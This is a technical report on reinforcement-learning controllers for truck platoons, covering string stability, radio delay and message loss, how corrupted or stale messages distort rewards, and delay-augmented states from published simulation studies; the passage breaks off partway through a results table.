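# Safety of reinforcement learning in vehicle platoons with delayed or attacked communication

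## Platoons, their radio messages and what a vehicle learns

A vehicle platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely and coordinate automatically by radio. In most platoons today, a person drives the front vehicle and computers control the rest. Freight companies are the main customers. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai permitted to conduct Level 4 autonomous truck platooning tests in Guangzhou* notes that trucks that keep short gaps meet less air resistance and take up less road. A company that can leave the rear cabs empty also pays fewer drivers.

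Researchers have proposed that each vehicle in such a line should learn how to follow by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and shifts towards actions that score better. The vehicle uses radio messages to decide when to brake, and it may also use them to judge whether braking was right. If a message arrives late, goes missing or comes from an attacker, the vehicle can make a driving error, which should end once good messages resume. The vehicle can also learn incorrect behaviour from the bad data, and this may last much longer than the original error.

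### What a vehicle senses and what it receives by radio

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a vehicle at a set distance behind the one in front, using only on-board sensors. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bavalatti, Kangralkar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual ones. Radar measures distance from the echo of radio waves, and lidar does the same with laser pulses. A pair of cameras set slightly apart gives depth from the differences between their images. The vehicle uses these sensors to measure its distance from the vehicle in front and the difference between their speeds. Heavy rain, fog, dirt on the sensor and sharp curves make the readings worse.

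Even a perfect radar would detect braking only after the vehicle ahead had begun to slow. When that vehicle brakes, its computer or driver issues a command, the brakes build up force, the vehicle decelerates, its speed falls, and the gap shrinks. Radar measures only the last two of these. A follower can estimate deceleration from successive speed readings, but the estimate is noisy and late. A radio message can carry the deceleration itself, or even the command that precedes it.

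Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) uses such messages in addition to the on-board sensors. Radio communication between vehicles is called V2V, and the wider term V2X also covers communication with roadside equipment and networks. If the messages stop, CACC is reduced to ACC.

Platoon designs differ in which vehicles send messages to which. *A survey on road safety and traffic efficiency vehicular applications* (2024) describes a common arrangement in which the leader sends periodic messages to every member and each member sends them to the vehicle behind it. Separate event-triggered messages announce that a vehicle is joining, leaving or braking in an emergency. In the current mobile-network standard, ETSI's *5G; Service requirements for enhanced V2X scenarios* (2026), all members likewise receive periodic data from the leader, which according to the standard lets vehicles follow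 less than a second apart. The standard's platooning clause, reproduced in iTecSpec's *5 Requirements*, requires the network to support reliable V2V communication between one vehicle and up to 19 others, and relative position along the road accurate to within half a metre.

### The gap, the vehicle and the growth of disturbances

Platoon controllers commonly aim for a gap that grows with speed:

d = r + h·v

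Here d is the desired distance to the vehicle ahead, r the distance to keep at a standstill, v the follower's speed and h the time gap in seconds. With r = 2 m, h = 1 s and v = 25 m/s (90 km/h), the follower aims for 27 m. Halving the time gap reduces this to 14.5 m.

The term h·v allows for the follower braking late. If two vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, but the follower starts braking later, it travels further before stopping by its speed times the delay. At 25 m/s, a delay of 0.1 s adds 2.5 m. A delay of 1 s adds 25 m, which uses up all of the original 27 m gap except the 2 m standstill distance.

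Vehicles also respond to their own commands with some lag. Boin, Lei and Yang (2022), in *AVDDPG*, a simulation study of platoon vehicles that learn to follow, use a simple model that is typical of the field. Position changes at the rate of speed, speed changes at the rate of acceleration a, and acceleration approaches the commanded value u at the rate

da/dt = (u − a)/τ

where τ is the driveline lag, the time the engine, gears and brakes need to respond. After a sudden new command, acceleration has covered about 63% of the distance to its new value when τ seconds have passed, and about 95% after 3τ. Boin and colleagues set τ to 0.1 s and also advance their simulation in steps of 0.1 s. Put these two values into their step-by-step equation and the lag shrinks to a single step: the acceleration at one step is exactly the command from the step before. A loaded truck is a good deal less obedient,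 and this is one reason to be careful about carrying numbers from such a simulation over to the road.

What distinguishes a platoon from a set of separate pairs is that a disturbance can travel down it. The leader brakes lightly, the next vehicle brakes a little harder, and the fifth may have to brake hard. A platoon has string stability if disturbances do not grow in this way. To make this exact, engineers treat any disturbance as a sum of oscillations, slow and fast, and compare the size A of each oscillation in one vehicle with its size in the vehicle ahead. The platoon is string stable if

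Aᵢ(ω) / Aᵢ₋₁(ω) ≤ 1 for every frequency ω and every follower i.

A controller that enlarges slow waves fails the test even if it smooths out quick jitters. At a ratio of only 1.1 per vehicle, a wave grows to more than two and a half times its original size after ten vehicles.

A short calculation shows what the radio contributes here. Suppose each follower commands the acceleration

u = k·e + c·w + f·a′

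where e is the actual gap minus the desired gap, w is the predecessor's speed minus the follower's own, and a′ is the predecessor's acceleration, received by radio. The constants k, c and f set how strongly the follower reacts to each, with f between 0 and 1. If one ignores driveline lag and message delay, comparing the oscillations of two successive vehicles gives a neat condition. The platoon is string stable exactly when

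k·h² + 2·c·h ≥ 2·(1 − f).

Suppose k = 0.25 and c = 0.5. Without messages, f is zero and the vehicle is running ACC, so the time gap must be at least 1.46 s. With f = 0.8, it can fall to 0.37 s. At 25 m/s, the minimum gaps are roughly 39 m and 11 m. Stronger reactions to the radar readings would also shorten the ACC gap, but lag and sensor noise limit how strong those reactions can be.

The same formula applies when a platoon loses the messages it relies on. At a time gap of half a second, the followers in this example are string stable with the radio and unstable without it. The worst oscillation, with a period of about 17 seconds, then grows by about 21% from each vehicle to the next, and by the fifth follower it is about 2.6 times as large. So a CACC vehicle that loses its messages has to widen its gap as well as switch controllers, and widening the gap takes time.

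### Delay, loss and interference

ETSI defines end-to-end latency as the time from when the source application transmits a piece of information to when the destination application receives it. In the same standard, it defines reliability as the probability of delivering a message of a given size within a given delay. A message that arrives too late therefore counts as a failure, like one that never arrives, which seems appropriate for a vehicle that has to brake.

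iTecSpec's *5 Requirements*, a page that copies an earlier standard for 4G networks, limits delay to 20 ms in one requirement, 100 ms between a vehicle and a roadside unit, and one second when a message travels through the network to a server. Measured delays can be much shorter. In *VALISENS* (2025), a trial of a cooperative driving system in Dresden, V2X messages took 3.0 ms on average and 5.0 ms at most, and had a range of more than a kilometre. The trial covered more than 2,700 messages over three hours around noon. It did not involve a platoon, and the range figure assumes a clear line of sight, which a car between two trucks doesn't have.

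In the braking example above, a follower at 25 m/s would travel only 12.5 cm during a 5 ms delay. But its information also ages between messages. If a vehicle sends ten messages per second, its follower's data are 100 ms old plus the latency just before the next message arrives, even when communication is working normally. Each lost message adds another 100 ms. After three losses in a row, the data are about 400 ms old, and in that time a predecessor that has begun to brake at 5 m/s² slows by 2 m/s. For control, the age of the newest message is often more useful to know than the latency of any single message.

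If one message in ten were lost and losses were independent, a run of three lost messages would start about once every hundred seconds. Real losses tend to cluster because their causes persist, such as a truck blocking the signal or many vehicles transmitting in the same place. When two transmissions overlap on the same frequencies, they interfere, and the receiver may be unable to decode either. An attacker can cause interference deliberately by jamming. *A survey on road safety and traffic efficiency vehicular applications* describes a test-track trial with a congested network, whose main conclusion was that platoons need a way to control congestion. It also describes a comparison in which more reliable direct links allowed trucks to drive closer together.

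In this report, link quality means how well the wireless connection between two vehicles works. The literature often calls this "channel quality". Signal strength, packet loss and the age of messages all measure it, but they can give different results. For example, the signal can be strong while messages arrive late because a congested sender holds them back.

### How a follower learns

The controller in the calculation above has three constants that an engineer picks by hand. In reinforcement learning, the vehicle adjusts its own control rule, which may have many thousands of constants. Boin and colleagues give a small example in which a single follower makes one decision every tenth of a second.

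The follower's state is the information available to it at each step. It consists of four numbers: the gap error, the speed difference, the follower's own acceleration and the acceleration of the vehicle ahead. On a real road, the follower would receive the last of these by radio, but the simulation supplies the correct value without delay. The follower's action is the acceleration it commands, between −2.5 and +2.5 m/s². Its policy, the rule that turns a state into an action, is a neural network with two hidden layers.

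After each action the follower receives a reward, which is always zero or negative:

reward = −(0.4·E + 0.2·W + 0.2·U + 0.2·J)

E, W and U are the sizes of the gap error, the speed difference and the command, each divided by its largest value; J is a similarly scaled measure of jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. If E and W are both 0.1, U is 0.2 and J is 0, the reward is −(0.04 + 0.02 + 0.04) = −0.10. The weights reflect a judgement about what good following is, and Boin and colleagues chose theirs by trying combinations on a grid. Safety affects the follower's training only through this number, so anything that falsifies the number also changes the goal the follower is trained towards. All the sensors, messages and computation that turn events on the road into this number make up the follower's reward channel.

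A follower that simply chased the next reward would drive badly, since a gentle command now may mean a large gap error in five seconds. It needs an estimate of what an action leads to. A second neural network, the critic, supplies one: Q(x, u), the total reward to expect after taking action u in state x. The critic learns by comparing its estimate with what came next,

Q(x, u) ≈ reward + γ·Q(x′, u′),

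where x′ is the following state, u′ the action the policy would choose there, and γ a factor just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, for instance, a reward ten seconds away still counts for a little over a third. Whenever the two sides differ, training moves the left side towards the right.

The policy then learns from the critic. For a given state, one can calculate whether the critic's estimate would rise if the action were slightly larger, and how each parameter θ of the policy would alter the action. Multiplying the two gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

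θ ← θ + α·(dQ/du)·(du/dθ)

This direction is the policy gradient, averaged in practice over a batch of remembered situations (64 in this study), and α is a small step size. Each such change is called a policy update. The reward affects this formula only through the critic, so a wrong reward distorts the critic's estimates and then every update that relies on them. The critic also trains repeatedly on stored experiences, so one bad measurement can affect its training many times.

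Two features of this method, called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), matter for safety. During training, the follower adds random noise to its actions so that it can learn the effects of actions it would not otherwise try. The result also depends on chance. Boin and colleagues trained a platoon of four vehicles four times, with each vehicle learning alone and only the random seed changing between runs. In a 60-second test, the average total reward per vehicle was −4.59, −7.39 and −4.51 in three of the runs and −123.58 in the other, although no message was late or missing in any of them.

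Three constants can handle this task, but Boin and colleagues hope that a learned controller will adapt better. In their view, conventional following models generalise poorly and do not update themselves when vehicles or conditions change. They do not argue that learning beats a good conventional controller, and they cite a comparison in which DDPG performed 5.8% worse, as measured by a cost function, than model predictive control, a standard method that plans ahead with an explicit model of the vehicle. The benefit of adaptation depends heavily on when the updating takes place.

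### When the learning takes place

In most research on learned platoon control, as in *AVDDPG*, the vehicle learns in simulation and its policy is then frozen. A frozen policy can still act badly on a late message, as a conventional controller can, but it cannot learn from the message, so the policy is unchanged once the radio recovers. Engineers can also test the exact policy that will drive the vehicle, and they would be unlikely to miss a run like the one that scored −123.58.

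A company can instead retrain centrally between trips. Vehicles record their journeys, and the company trains a new policy on the records, tests it and sends it to the fleet. FreightWaves' *International, PlusAI and Ryder launch autonomous trial on Texas lane* describes such a cycle for automated trucks that do not platoon. Data from the road go into PlusAI's machine-learning loop, and the company describes software development cycles of "a matter of weeks". Bad radio data can enter the records and affect the new policy, which then reaches many vehicles at once. But a cycle of weeks leaves time to catch errors. If a truck's message about its braking never reached the truck behind, the braking truck's own log still contains the true value, and the company can compare the two trucks' logs before training on either.

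A vehicle that learns while driving has no such pause. It updates its policy on the road, perhaps within seconds of the events it learns from, and keeps driving with the new policy. It may have to compute a reward before the message that would correct that reward arrives. The vehicle then collects its next data under the new policy, and the vehicles behind must react to whatever it does. If vehicles share parameters, meaning that they combine what they have learned, a wrong update can reach others even if none of them brakes. The question of whether to learn less when the radio link is poor is most pressing here, although a company that retrains centrally faces a slower version of it when it decides which records to trust.

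### Platoons on the road in 2026

Commercial platooning exists, but on a small scale. The Chinese company Pony.ai announced in *Pony AI Inc. Becomes the First Company in China Approved* (2025) that it could begin tests on the Beijing–Tianjin–Tanggu Expressway in a "1+N" formation, with a safety operator required only in the lead truck. By April 2026, it held permits for platooning on two expressways with nobody in the cabs of the following trucks, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026). The company reported in *Scaling Autonomous Freight* (2026) that production had begun on its newest heavy trucks, which can drive alone or in a platoon. Pony.ai had about 200 trucks in November 2025 and expects 500 to 1,000 of the new model to be deployed within two or three years, but it does not say how many of them will platoon. The seller's own forecast,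 based on trials and published in *Pony.ai Announces Gen-4 Autonomous Truck Lineup*, is that one human-driven truck leading four driverless ones would cut freight costs per kilometre by 29%.

In the United States, the defence company Kratos (2026) ran a platoon of two trucks from North Carolina to California in June, a trip of more than 2,500 miles according to CDLLife's *Platooning autonomous trucks haul ‘critical race equipment’ for NASCAR on 2,500-mile trek*. A person drove the lead truck, and a safety rider sat in the automated one behind it. ReleaseWire's *2017 Florida Automated Vehicles (FAV) Summit* (2017) describes an earlier Kratos vehicle, a driverless road-works truck that found its way using navigation data sent over V2V radio by the vehicle ahead. Ohio and Indiana put two trucks with platooning technology on Interstate 70 in April 2025, with professional drivers on board, as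 Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026) reports.

Neither Pony.ai nor Kratos has announced a platoon that learns while driving, but press releases are poor evidence about software, and a company might update a policy on the road without advertising it. Pony.ai comes closest to claiming such learning. It calls its training system, PonyWorld, a full reinforcement-learning system "spanning cloud-side training and onboard deployment". This most likely means that the company uses fleet data to improve a simulated world, trains its driving software there, and sends the result to the trucks. Pony.ai does not state that a truck changes its own policy during a trip, or that the software that keeps the gap in a platoon is learned at all. Kratos mentions GPS, on-board sensors and vehicle controls, but not learning. For now, the evidence on how a platoon that learns while driving would behave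 comes almost entirely from simulation.

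## How a vehicle's reward comes to depend on the radio link

A simulator holds the true position and speed of every vehicle, so it can compute a follower's reward without error. A follower that learns on the road has to work out its reward from its sensors, messages and sometimes scores that other vehicles send. This can introduce several kinds of error into the reward, which do different kinds of damage.

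### Four faults in the reward channel

Let R be the reward that the designer's formula gives when every quantity in it is correct, and R̂ the number the learner actually receives. Random noise adds an error ε to each reward:

R̂ₜ = Rₜ + εₜ

where ε averages zero for every state and action. Noise slows learning but does not change what the vehicle is learning towards, because the errors tend to cancel. In the average of a batch of 64 experiences, the noise is typically one eighth of what it is in a single reward.

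With a pure delay, the reward is correct but arrives n steps late:

R̂ₜ = Rₜ₋ₙ

If a delayed reward carries a timestamp, the vehicle can match it to the action that produced it, and the delay only postpones learning. Without a timestamp, the vehicle credits the wrong action. For a follower that decides every 0.1 s, a delay of 0.3 s shifts each reward by three actions, so if it brakes and then releases the brake, it may credit the release with the reward for braking.

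Systematic corruption adds an error that does not average out:

R̂ₜ = Rₜ + b(x, u)

Here b depends on the state x and the action u. A badly aligned radar or an attacker can cause this, and more data only makes the vehicle more confident in the wrong answer. Even a large b is harmless if it is the same for every state and action and the vehicle cannot end the run early, because every choice then gains or loses equally and the best policy stays the same. Differences in b cause harm by making some actions look better than they are.

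Non-stationarity means that the expected reward for a given state and action changes over time in a way the state does not capture. Expected reward here includes later rewards, and the critic's Q is an estimate of the total. Each individual reward may be correct, but experiences from last week, or even a minute ago, no longer describe what an action leads to now. A learner of the kind Boin and colleagues used keeps training on them.

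Random noise in a message can systematically corrupt the reward computed from it. Suppose a message gives a position with random noise whose standard deviation is 1 m, and the reward penalises the size of the gap error. A follower at exactly the right distance will appear to be 0.8 m off on average, since errors in both directions count against it, while one that is 5 m off will still appear to be 5 m off on average. The reward therefore becomes flatter around the best gap, and the follower gains less by correcting small errors. If the noise grows whenever the radio link is poor, and the follower's state contains no measure of link quality, the expected reward also changes over time.

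In a platoon, non-stationarity can come from messages of varying age, team rewards sent by radio, and other vehicles that are learning at the same time.

### Rewards computed from old messages

Radar gives a follower its gap and speed difference without any message, but normally only for the vehicle directly ahead, and some reward designs need more than that. *DCT-MARL* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulates a platoon of six vehicles that send their position, speed and acceleration, with a timestamp, every 100 ms. It defines the gap error between any two vehicles that communicate, even if others drive between them. For a vehicle two places ahead, the formula needs that vehicle's position and the speed of the vehicle in between, so a follower on the road would depend on messages for at least part of the calculation.

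An example shows how much the age of a message matters. A predecessor travelling at 25 m/s sends a message and immediately starts braking at 4 m/s². When the message is 0.2 s old, the predecessor has slowed to 24.2 m/s, so the received speed is 0.8 m/s too high. The predecessor has also moved forward by

25 × 0.2 − ½ × 4 × 0.2² = 4.92 m.

A follower that takes the received position as current computes a gap that is 4.92 m too short. If it instead uses the timestamp and assumes constant speed, it adds 5 m to the predecessor's position, and the computed gap is 0.08 m too long.

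To carry these errors into a reward, take Boin and colleagues' weights of 0.4 for the gap error and 0.2 for the speed difference, and assume largest values of 10 m and 5 m/s. Suppose the follower is in fact at exactly the desired gap and the same speed as its predecessor, so that both terms should be zero. With the 0.2 s old position taken as current, they add up to

−(0.4 × 4.92/10 + 0.2 × 0.8/5) = −0.229.

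With extrapolation, the result is −0.035. The same calculation for other ages gives:

| Age of message | Speed error | Position error, taken as current | Reward | Position error, extrapolated | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.4 m/s | 2.48 m | −0.115 | 0.02 m | −0.017 |
| 0.2 s | 0.8 m/s | 4.92 m | −0.229 | 0.08 m | −0.035 |
| 0.4 s | 1.6 m/s | 9.68 m | −0.451 | 0.32 m | −0.077 |

A timestamp removes most of the error in the reward, and nearly all of what remains comes from the speed. The remaining error of −0.035 is still several times the penalty that a well-trained follower would normally receive. In the best four-vehicle run by Boin and colleagues without parameter sharing, the total reward was −4.51 over 600 steps, or about −0.0075 per step. This comparison is rough because their largest values may differ from 10 m and 5 m/s.

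The direction of the remaining error is more worrying than its size, because the reward favours not braking until a newer message arrives. Suppose a follower at 25 m/s was keeping the desired 27 m (a time gap of 1 s) when its predecessor started to brake, and 0.2 s later it has not reacted. By extrapolation, the predecessor is still travelling at 25 m/s and is still 27 m ahead, so the follower scores zero, the best possible score, on both terms. A follower that had braked in time would score worse.

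When a safety penalty has a threshold, an error in the computed gap can also trigger the penalty wrongly or prevent it. Xu and colleagues subtract 10 from the reward for every metre by which the gap is below a safe minimum. A follower that is 2 m clear of the limit, but treats the 0.2 s old position as current, computes that it is 2.92 m too close and receives a penalty of 29.2. With extrapolation, a follower that is 5 cm too close computes that it is 3 cm clear and receives no penalty.

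If every message were exactly 0.2 s old, the reward would be systematically corrupted. A follower cruising at a steady 25 m/s that treats received positions as current would always compute a gap 5 m too short. It would therefore earn the highest reward at a true gap of 32 m, as if the designer had asked for a time gap of 1.2 s. This wastes road space but is stable and errs on the safe side. If the message age varies, the gap that earns the highest reward varies too, from 28.25 m for messages 0.05 s old to 37 m for messages 0.4 s old. If the follower's state comes from radar and doesn't include message age, the same state and action earn different rewards at different times. If the state comes from the same messages as the reward, both contain the same error, so the reward may look consistent while the true gap changes with the radio link.

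Adding the age to the state, as Xu and colleagues do, lets the learner tell these cases apart. They also replace the reward with its expected value given what the vehicle knows:

R̃(S, u) = E[ R(x, u) | S ]

where x is the true state and S is the vehicle's own information, including the delay and its last command. This is the right quantity to learn from when x is hidden, and a simulator can supply it because it has x. A vehicle on the road would have to estimate it from past cases in which it later found out the truth. The estimate would hold only as long as old messages kept the same relation to true states. Denser traffic, with more sudden braking, would change that relation even if the delays stayed the same.

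### Team rewards and local rewards

A follower with a purely local reward gains nothing by braking gently for the benefit of the vehicles behind it. Team rewards are meant to correct this. *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control* (2024) combines both kinds:

R = w₁·(team reward) + w₂·(sum of local rewards)

with w₁ + w₂ = 1. The team reward reflects string stability, and each local reward scores one vehicle's efficiency and safety. In *Scalable Decentralized Cooperative Platoon using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), each vehicle learns to increase its own total reward and also the totals of the vehicles it is connected to by radio. The intention is that a vehicle cooperates when this pays and drives independently when cooperation would cost it too much.

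Computing a team reward on the road requires collecting the vehicles' scores by radio, so the reward depends on the link. Suppose four vehicles in a platoon of five score −0.05 and the last one, which is braking hard, scores −0.50. The average is −0.14, but if the last vehicle's score doesn't arrive and the others average only the scores they have, they get −0.05. The expected team reward is −0.131 if one in ten of the last vehicle's messages is lost and −0.095 if half are lost, so the team appears to drive better as the link gets worse. This error need not be random, because the last vehicle is farthest from the front and, in a platoon without string stability, has the largest disturbances.

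Researchers largely avoid the problem by training before deployment. *Communication-Efficient MARL for Platoon Stability and Energy-efficiency Co-optimization* (2024) gives each vehicle only a local reward and assumes extensive offline training and testing, so no vehicle learns on the road. *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control* uses a combined reward, along with a central critic that has global information during training. Losing the combined reward would matter only if the platoon kept learning after deployment.

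There is also an argument against team rewards that is unrelated to radio. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Peake, McCalmon and colleagues, 2020) compared individual rewards with a shared average in simulated platoons of three and five cars. The cars moved along a row of grid cells behind a leader that repeatedly braked hard and accelerated again. Each follower's reward penalized collisions, deviations from a three-cell gap and time taken. A run succeeded if every car reached the end within 100 steps without a rear-end collision.

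Cars with individual rewards learned faster and reached a higher success rate than cars with the shared reward, which braked more often and took longer to arrive. Peake and colleagues attribute this to the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of telling whose action earned the reward. In a five-car average, each car's own score counts for a fifth. If all five scores vary independently and by similar amounts, the standard deviation due to the other four cars is twice that due to the car's own driving, so a car's reward can fall even when its driving improves.

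The gaps that the trained cars kept give a less one-sided result. This table shows the typical error in cells (the root mean square), so lower is better:

| Messages between cars | 3 cars, individual reward | 3 cars, shared reward | 5 cars, individual reward | 5 cars, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.36 | 1.42 |
| Every car broadcasts to all | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
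| Cars learn when and what to send | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.02 |

Individual rewards did clearly better when the cars had learned what to send. When every car broadcast everything, the shared reward did somewhat better, though Peake and colleagues had trained the cars with shared rewards for 5,000 extra epochs before this test. They ran each design five times and reported the most effective policies, so the table is weak evidence of how a typical run performs. Measuring the size of the gap error also doesn't test string stability in the strict sense. The shared reward was always the correct average, so the study supports local rewards because they are easier to learn from. The case for them on a poor radio link is a separate inference, based on the fact that a reward that isn't sent by radio can't be lost in transmission.

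Combining a vehicle's individual reward with the team reward limits the effect of errors in the team reward. If the team reward has a weight of 0.3, an error of 0.1 in it changes the combined reward by 0.03. However, the vehicle also has less incentive to protect the vehicles behind it than it would with the team reward alone.

### A local reward whose expected value still moves

The reward in Boin and colleagues' simulation does not seem to depend on the radio link. The follower can calculate the gap error and speed difference from radar and speedometer readings, and it has its own command. Their equation calculates the fourth term, which they call jerk, from the follower's own acceleration, which an accelerometer measures. If these sensors work, the follower needs the radio only for the predecessor's acceleration, which is part of the state but not the reward.

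The follower's learning problem changes whenever its predecessor learns. In the simulation, a command that the predecessor gives at step k becomes its acceleration at step k + 1, then changes the speed difference at step k + 2 and the gap error at step k + 3. The follower's reward at step k depends only on its own state and action at that step, so the predecessor's command at step k does not affect it. Rewards from step k + 2 onwards depend partly on that command, and the critic's estimate Q includes those rewards.

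Suppose a follower starts at the right gap and speed and holds its speed for one second. Early in training, the predecessor tends to brake at 2 m/s² in this situation. After a second, ignoring driveline lag, the follower is 2 m/s too fast and 1 m too close. With the same assumed largest values of 10 m and 5 m/s, its reward at that moment is −0.12. Later, the predecessor has learned to brake at only 0.5 m/s², so the same behaviour from the same starting state leaves the follower 0.5 m/s too fast and 0.25 m too close, for a reward of −0.03. The expected reward has changed even though the reward rule is the same and every measurement is correct.

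This shift remains even with a perfect radio link. A fresh message gives the predecessor's current acceleration, but not how its policy will respond a second later or how further training will change that response. The follower's memory also still contains experiences with the predecessor's old policy.

Boin and colleagues describe how each follower's learning depends on the vehicle ahead. The leader drives randomly, but the pattern of its driving stays the same, so the first follower has a fixed problem to learn. The second follower learns behind the first, which is also still learning, and they expect the second to settle later. In their tests without parameter sharing, the average total reward per vehicle was −3.55 with three followers and −5.93 with five. This is consistent with learning getting harder towards the back, but disturbances can also grow larger in a longer platoon, and the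 averages cannot separate the two effects.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report a starker result in *Communication-Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*. In their simulation, each vehicle learns to adjust two constants of a standard car-following model. Its local reward penalises strong acceleration, gaps below 10 m, and departures from a 20 m gap or a speed of 15 m/s. Xu and colleagues credit this paper with the comparison in platoons of three and five, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite that comparison as earlier work and tested platoons of two, eight and twelve.

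In the easier of two tasks, a platoon of eight had to close a large gap at the front, and no method caused a collision. In the harder task, all eight vehicles started well above the target speed and had to slow down together over 30 seconds. Vehicles that learned independently from local rewards collided in all 50 tests. They exchanged no messages, so no radio fault could have contributed. Chen and colleagues attribute the collisions to non-stationarity.

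That explanation is plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not test it directly, for instance by letting one vehicle learn while the others kept fixed policies. A vehicle without messages also lacks information about braking further ahead, and that alone could cause collisions. Collisions fell to 14 in 50 when each learner also received information about its neighbours' policies, which supports their explanation. But communication alone does not reliably prevent collisions. Three methods in which vehicles learned what to send one another still produced between 22 and 38. Chen and colleagues' own method, in which each vehicle moves its critic slightly towards those of its neighbours, had none. On the road, that exchange would depend on the radio link.

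These results need not contradict those of Peake and colleagues. Independent learners did well in short platoons on a coarse grid but failed in a longer platoon that had to brake together from high speed, and Chen and colleagues also found them adequate in the simpler task. However, Chen and colleagues did not test independent learners trained on a pure team reward, so it is unclear whether that reward would have prevented the collisions or made learning worse because credit is hard to assign among eight vehicles.

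## Learning to drive with late and missing messages

Late messages affect both the state a follower acts on and the reward it learns from. Even if a simulator supplies a perfect reward, the follower must choose its next command based on information that may be a quarter of a second old. The standard fix performs well in simulation, but it can't recover what the vehicle ahead has done since its last message.

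### Why an old observation is not enough

The critic, Q(x, u), gives one estimate for each pair of state and action. This works only if the state has the Markov property, meaning that it contains everything relevant to what happens next, so also knowing the past would not improve the prediction. The current gap error, speed difference and accelerations of the two vehicles nearly meet this condition, but the same measurements from a quarter of a second ago do not, because both vehicles have acted since.

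Suppose a follower makes a decision every 0.05 s using observations that are five steps old, and its predecessor holds a steady speed. The follower is 1 m/s too fast. It commands an acceleration of four times the observed speed difference, so it brakes at 4 m/s². Ignoring driveline lag, it matches the predecessor's speed after five steps, but its newest observation still shows it going 1 m/s too fast, so it keeps braking. By the time an observation shows equal speeds, the follower is 0.6 m/s too slow and has to accelerate again, and the vehicles behind it have to react to these speed changes.

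An observed difference of 1 m/s required hard braking at the first step but no braking at the sixth. A critic that receives only the observation can't distinguish these cases, so it learns an average of the two.

### Adding the delay and recent actions

The follower in this example could have avoided the mistake by remembering its own commands. Braking at 4 m/s² for five steps of 0.05 s removes 1 m/s, so the true difference must be zero. In 1992, Altman and Nain used this idea for decisions under a constant delay: they added the actions taken since the last observation to the state, which turns the delayed problem into an ordinary one. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Timescale Control and Communications with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to a platoon in which the delay varies. Their augmented state at step k is

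S(k) = ( x(k−d), u(k−D), …, u(k−1), d )

where d is now the delay in steps, x(k−d) the newest observation available, u the follower's own past commands and D the longest possible delay. With a constant delay, the last d commands would be enough. A neural network needs the same number of inputs at every step, so Liu and colleagues always include D commands and leave the network to learn which of them matter at each value of d. The follower can calculate d because its predecessor reports how many messages are still waiting in its queue. A timestamp on each message would serve the same purpose.

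The reward needs a matching change. Liu and colleagues use the expected true reward given the augmented state, as Xu and colleagues later did. Written out as a sum, it is

R̃(S, u) = Σ P(x | S) · R(x, u)

The sum covers every true state x that is possible given S. Suppose that, given what the follower has received, there is a 20% chance that its predecessor has started to brake. If the reward for holding speed is −0.20 when the predecessor has started to brake and −0.02 otherwise, the expected reward is −0.056.

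Liu and colleagues prove that the best policy for this redefined problem is also the best policy for the original problem with delayed observations. This holds because a policy that receives only S must respond identically to all the true states that share the same S, so averaging the reward over those states doesn't change which policy earns more. The theorem compares only policies that are subject to the delay, so it doesn't guarantee that any of them will drive as well as a vehicle without delay.

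Training does not require calculating R̃, because the simulator supplies the true rewards and the critic learns their average over many experiences with similar S. A vehicle that learns on the road has no source of true rewards.

However, the follower could wait to calculate the reward. If every message eventually arrives with its timestamp, the follower learns the true state of step k a few steps later and can then calculate the correct reward for that step. A wait of 0.25 s would hardly slow down learning. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but it would be possible because their senders transmit every message in order. They mention a common alternative in which each new message replaces any older one still in the queue. This can give the follower fresher data to drive by, but replaced messages, like lost packets, never reach the follower, so it lacks the data to calculate some of the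 late rewards.

### What the predecessor did after its last message

The second part of the same work, also titled *Multi-Timescale Control and Communications with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2023), contains a derivation that makes the limit of this repair exact. In their model, the driving state changes from one step to the next according to

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + C·u′(k)

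where u is the follower's command and u′ the predecessor's. The matrix A describes how gaps and speeds evolve without new commands, while B and C describe the effect of each vehicle's command. If the newest observation is two steps old, applying the equation twice gives

x(k) = A²·x(k−2) + A·B·u(k−2) + B·u(k−1) + A·C·u′(k−2) + C·u′(k−1)

The augmented state supplies the first three terms. The last two depend on what the predecessor commanded after it sent its message, so the follower cannot obtain them from its memory.

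These missing terms account for the errors that remained after extrapolation in the earlier example, where the predecessor brakes just after sending a message. Under steady braking, the speed error grows in proportion to the delay, and the position error grows with the square of the delay.

The proof that the augmented state has the Markov property avoids this problem by assumption. Liu and colleagues treat the undelayed driving state as Markov, "ignoring the impact of the predecessors' actions". This approximation is reasonable when the vehicle ahead drives steadily but poor when it has just started an emergency stop. If the predecessor is also learning, what it might have done since its last message changes during training too, which is one of the sources of non-stationarity described earlier.

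Lei and colleagues conclude from the same equation that the harm from a delay depends on how much the predecessor's command has varied since the message was sent. If the command has not changed, the follower can reconstruct the current state exactly, and the delay does no harm.

### Training on realistic delays

Liu and colleagues tested their method on five simulated vehicles. The leader followed speeds recorded in real traffic, with 800 recordings for training and 100 for testing. The vehicles started at 10 m/s, within half a metre of their desired gaps, and each run lasted six seconds. A simulation of the cellular radio, run in one-millisecond steps, determined when each message arrived. The platoon shared its frequencies with two vehicles that were uploading other data. At this stage, the platoon's members chose their frequencies and transmission power at random.

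They trained the followers in three ways and tested each version in the simulated radio environment. One version trained on delays drawn at random from one to five steps (0.05 to 0.25 s) instead of delays from the radio simulation. Another received the delayed observation but not the length of the delay or the past commands.

| Delays in training | State | Total reward of four followers | Episodes until performance settled |
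|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated radio | Augmented | −1.98 | about 600 |
| Simulated radio | Delayed observation only | −3.71 | about 3,000 |
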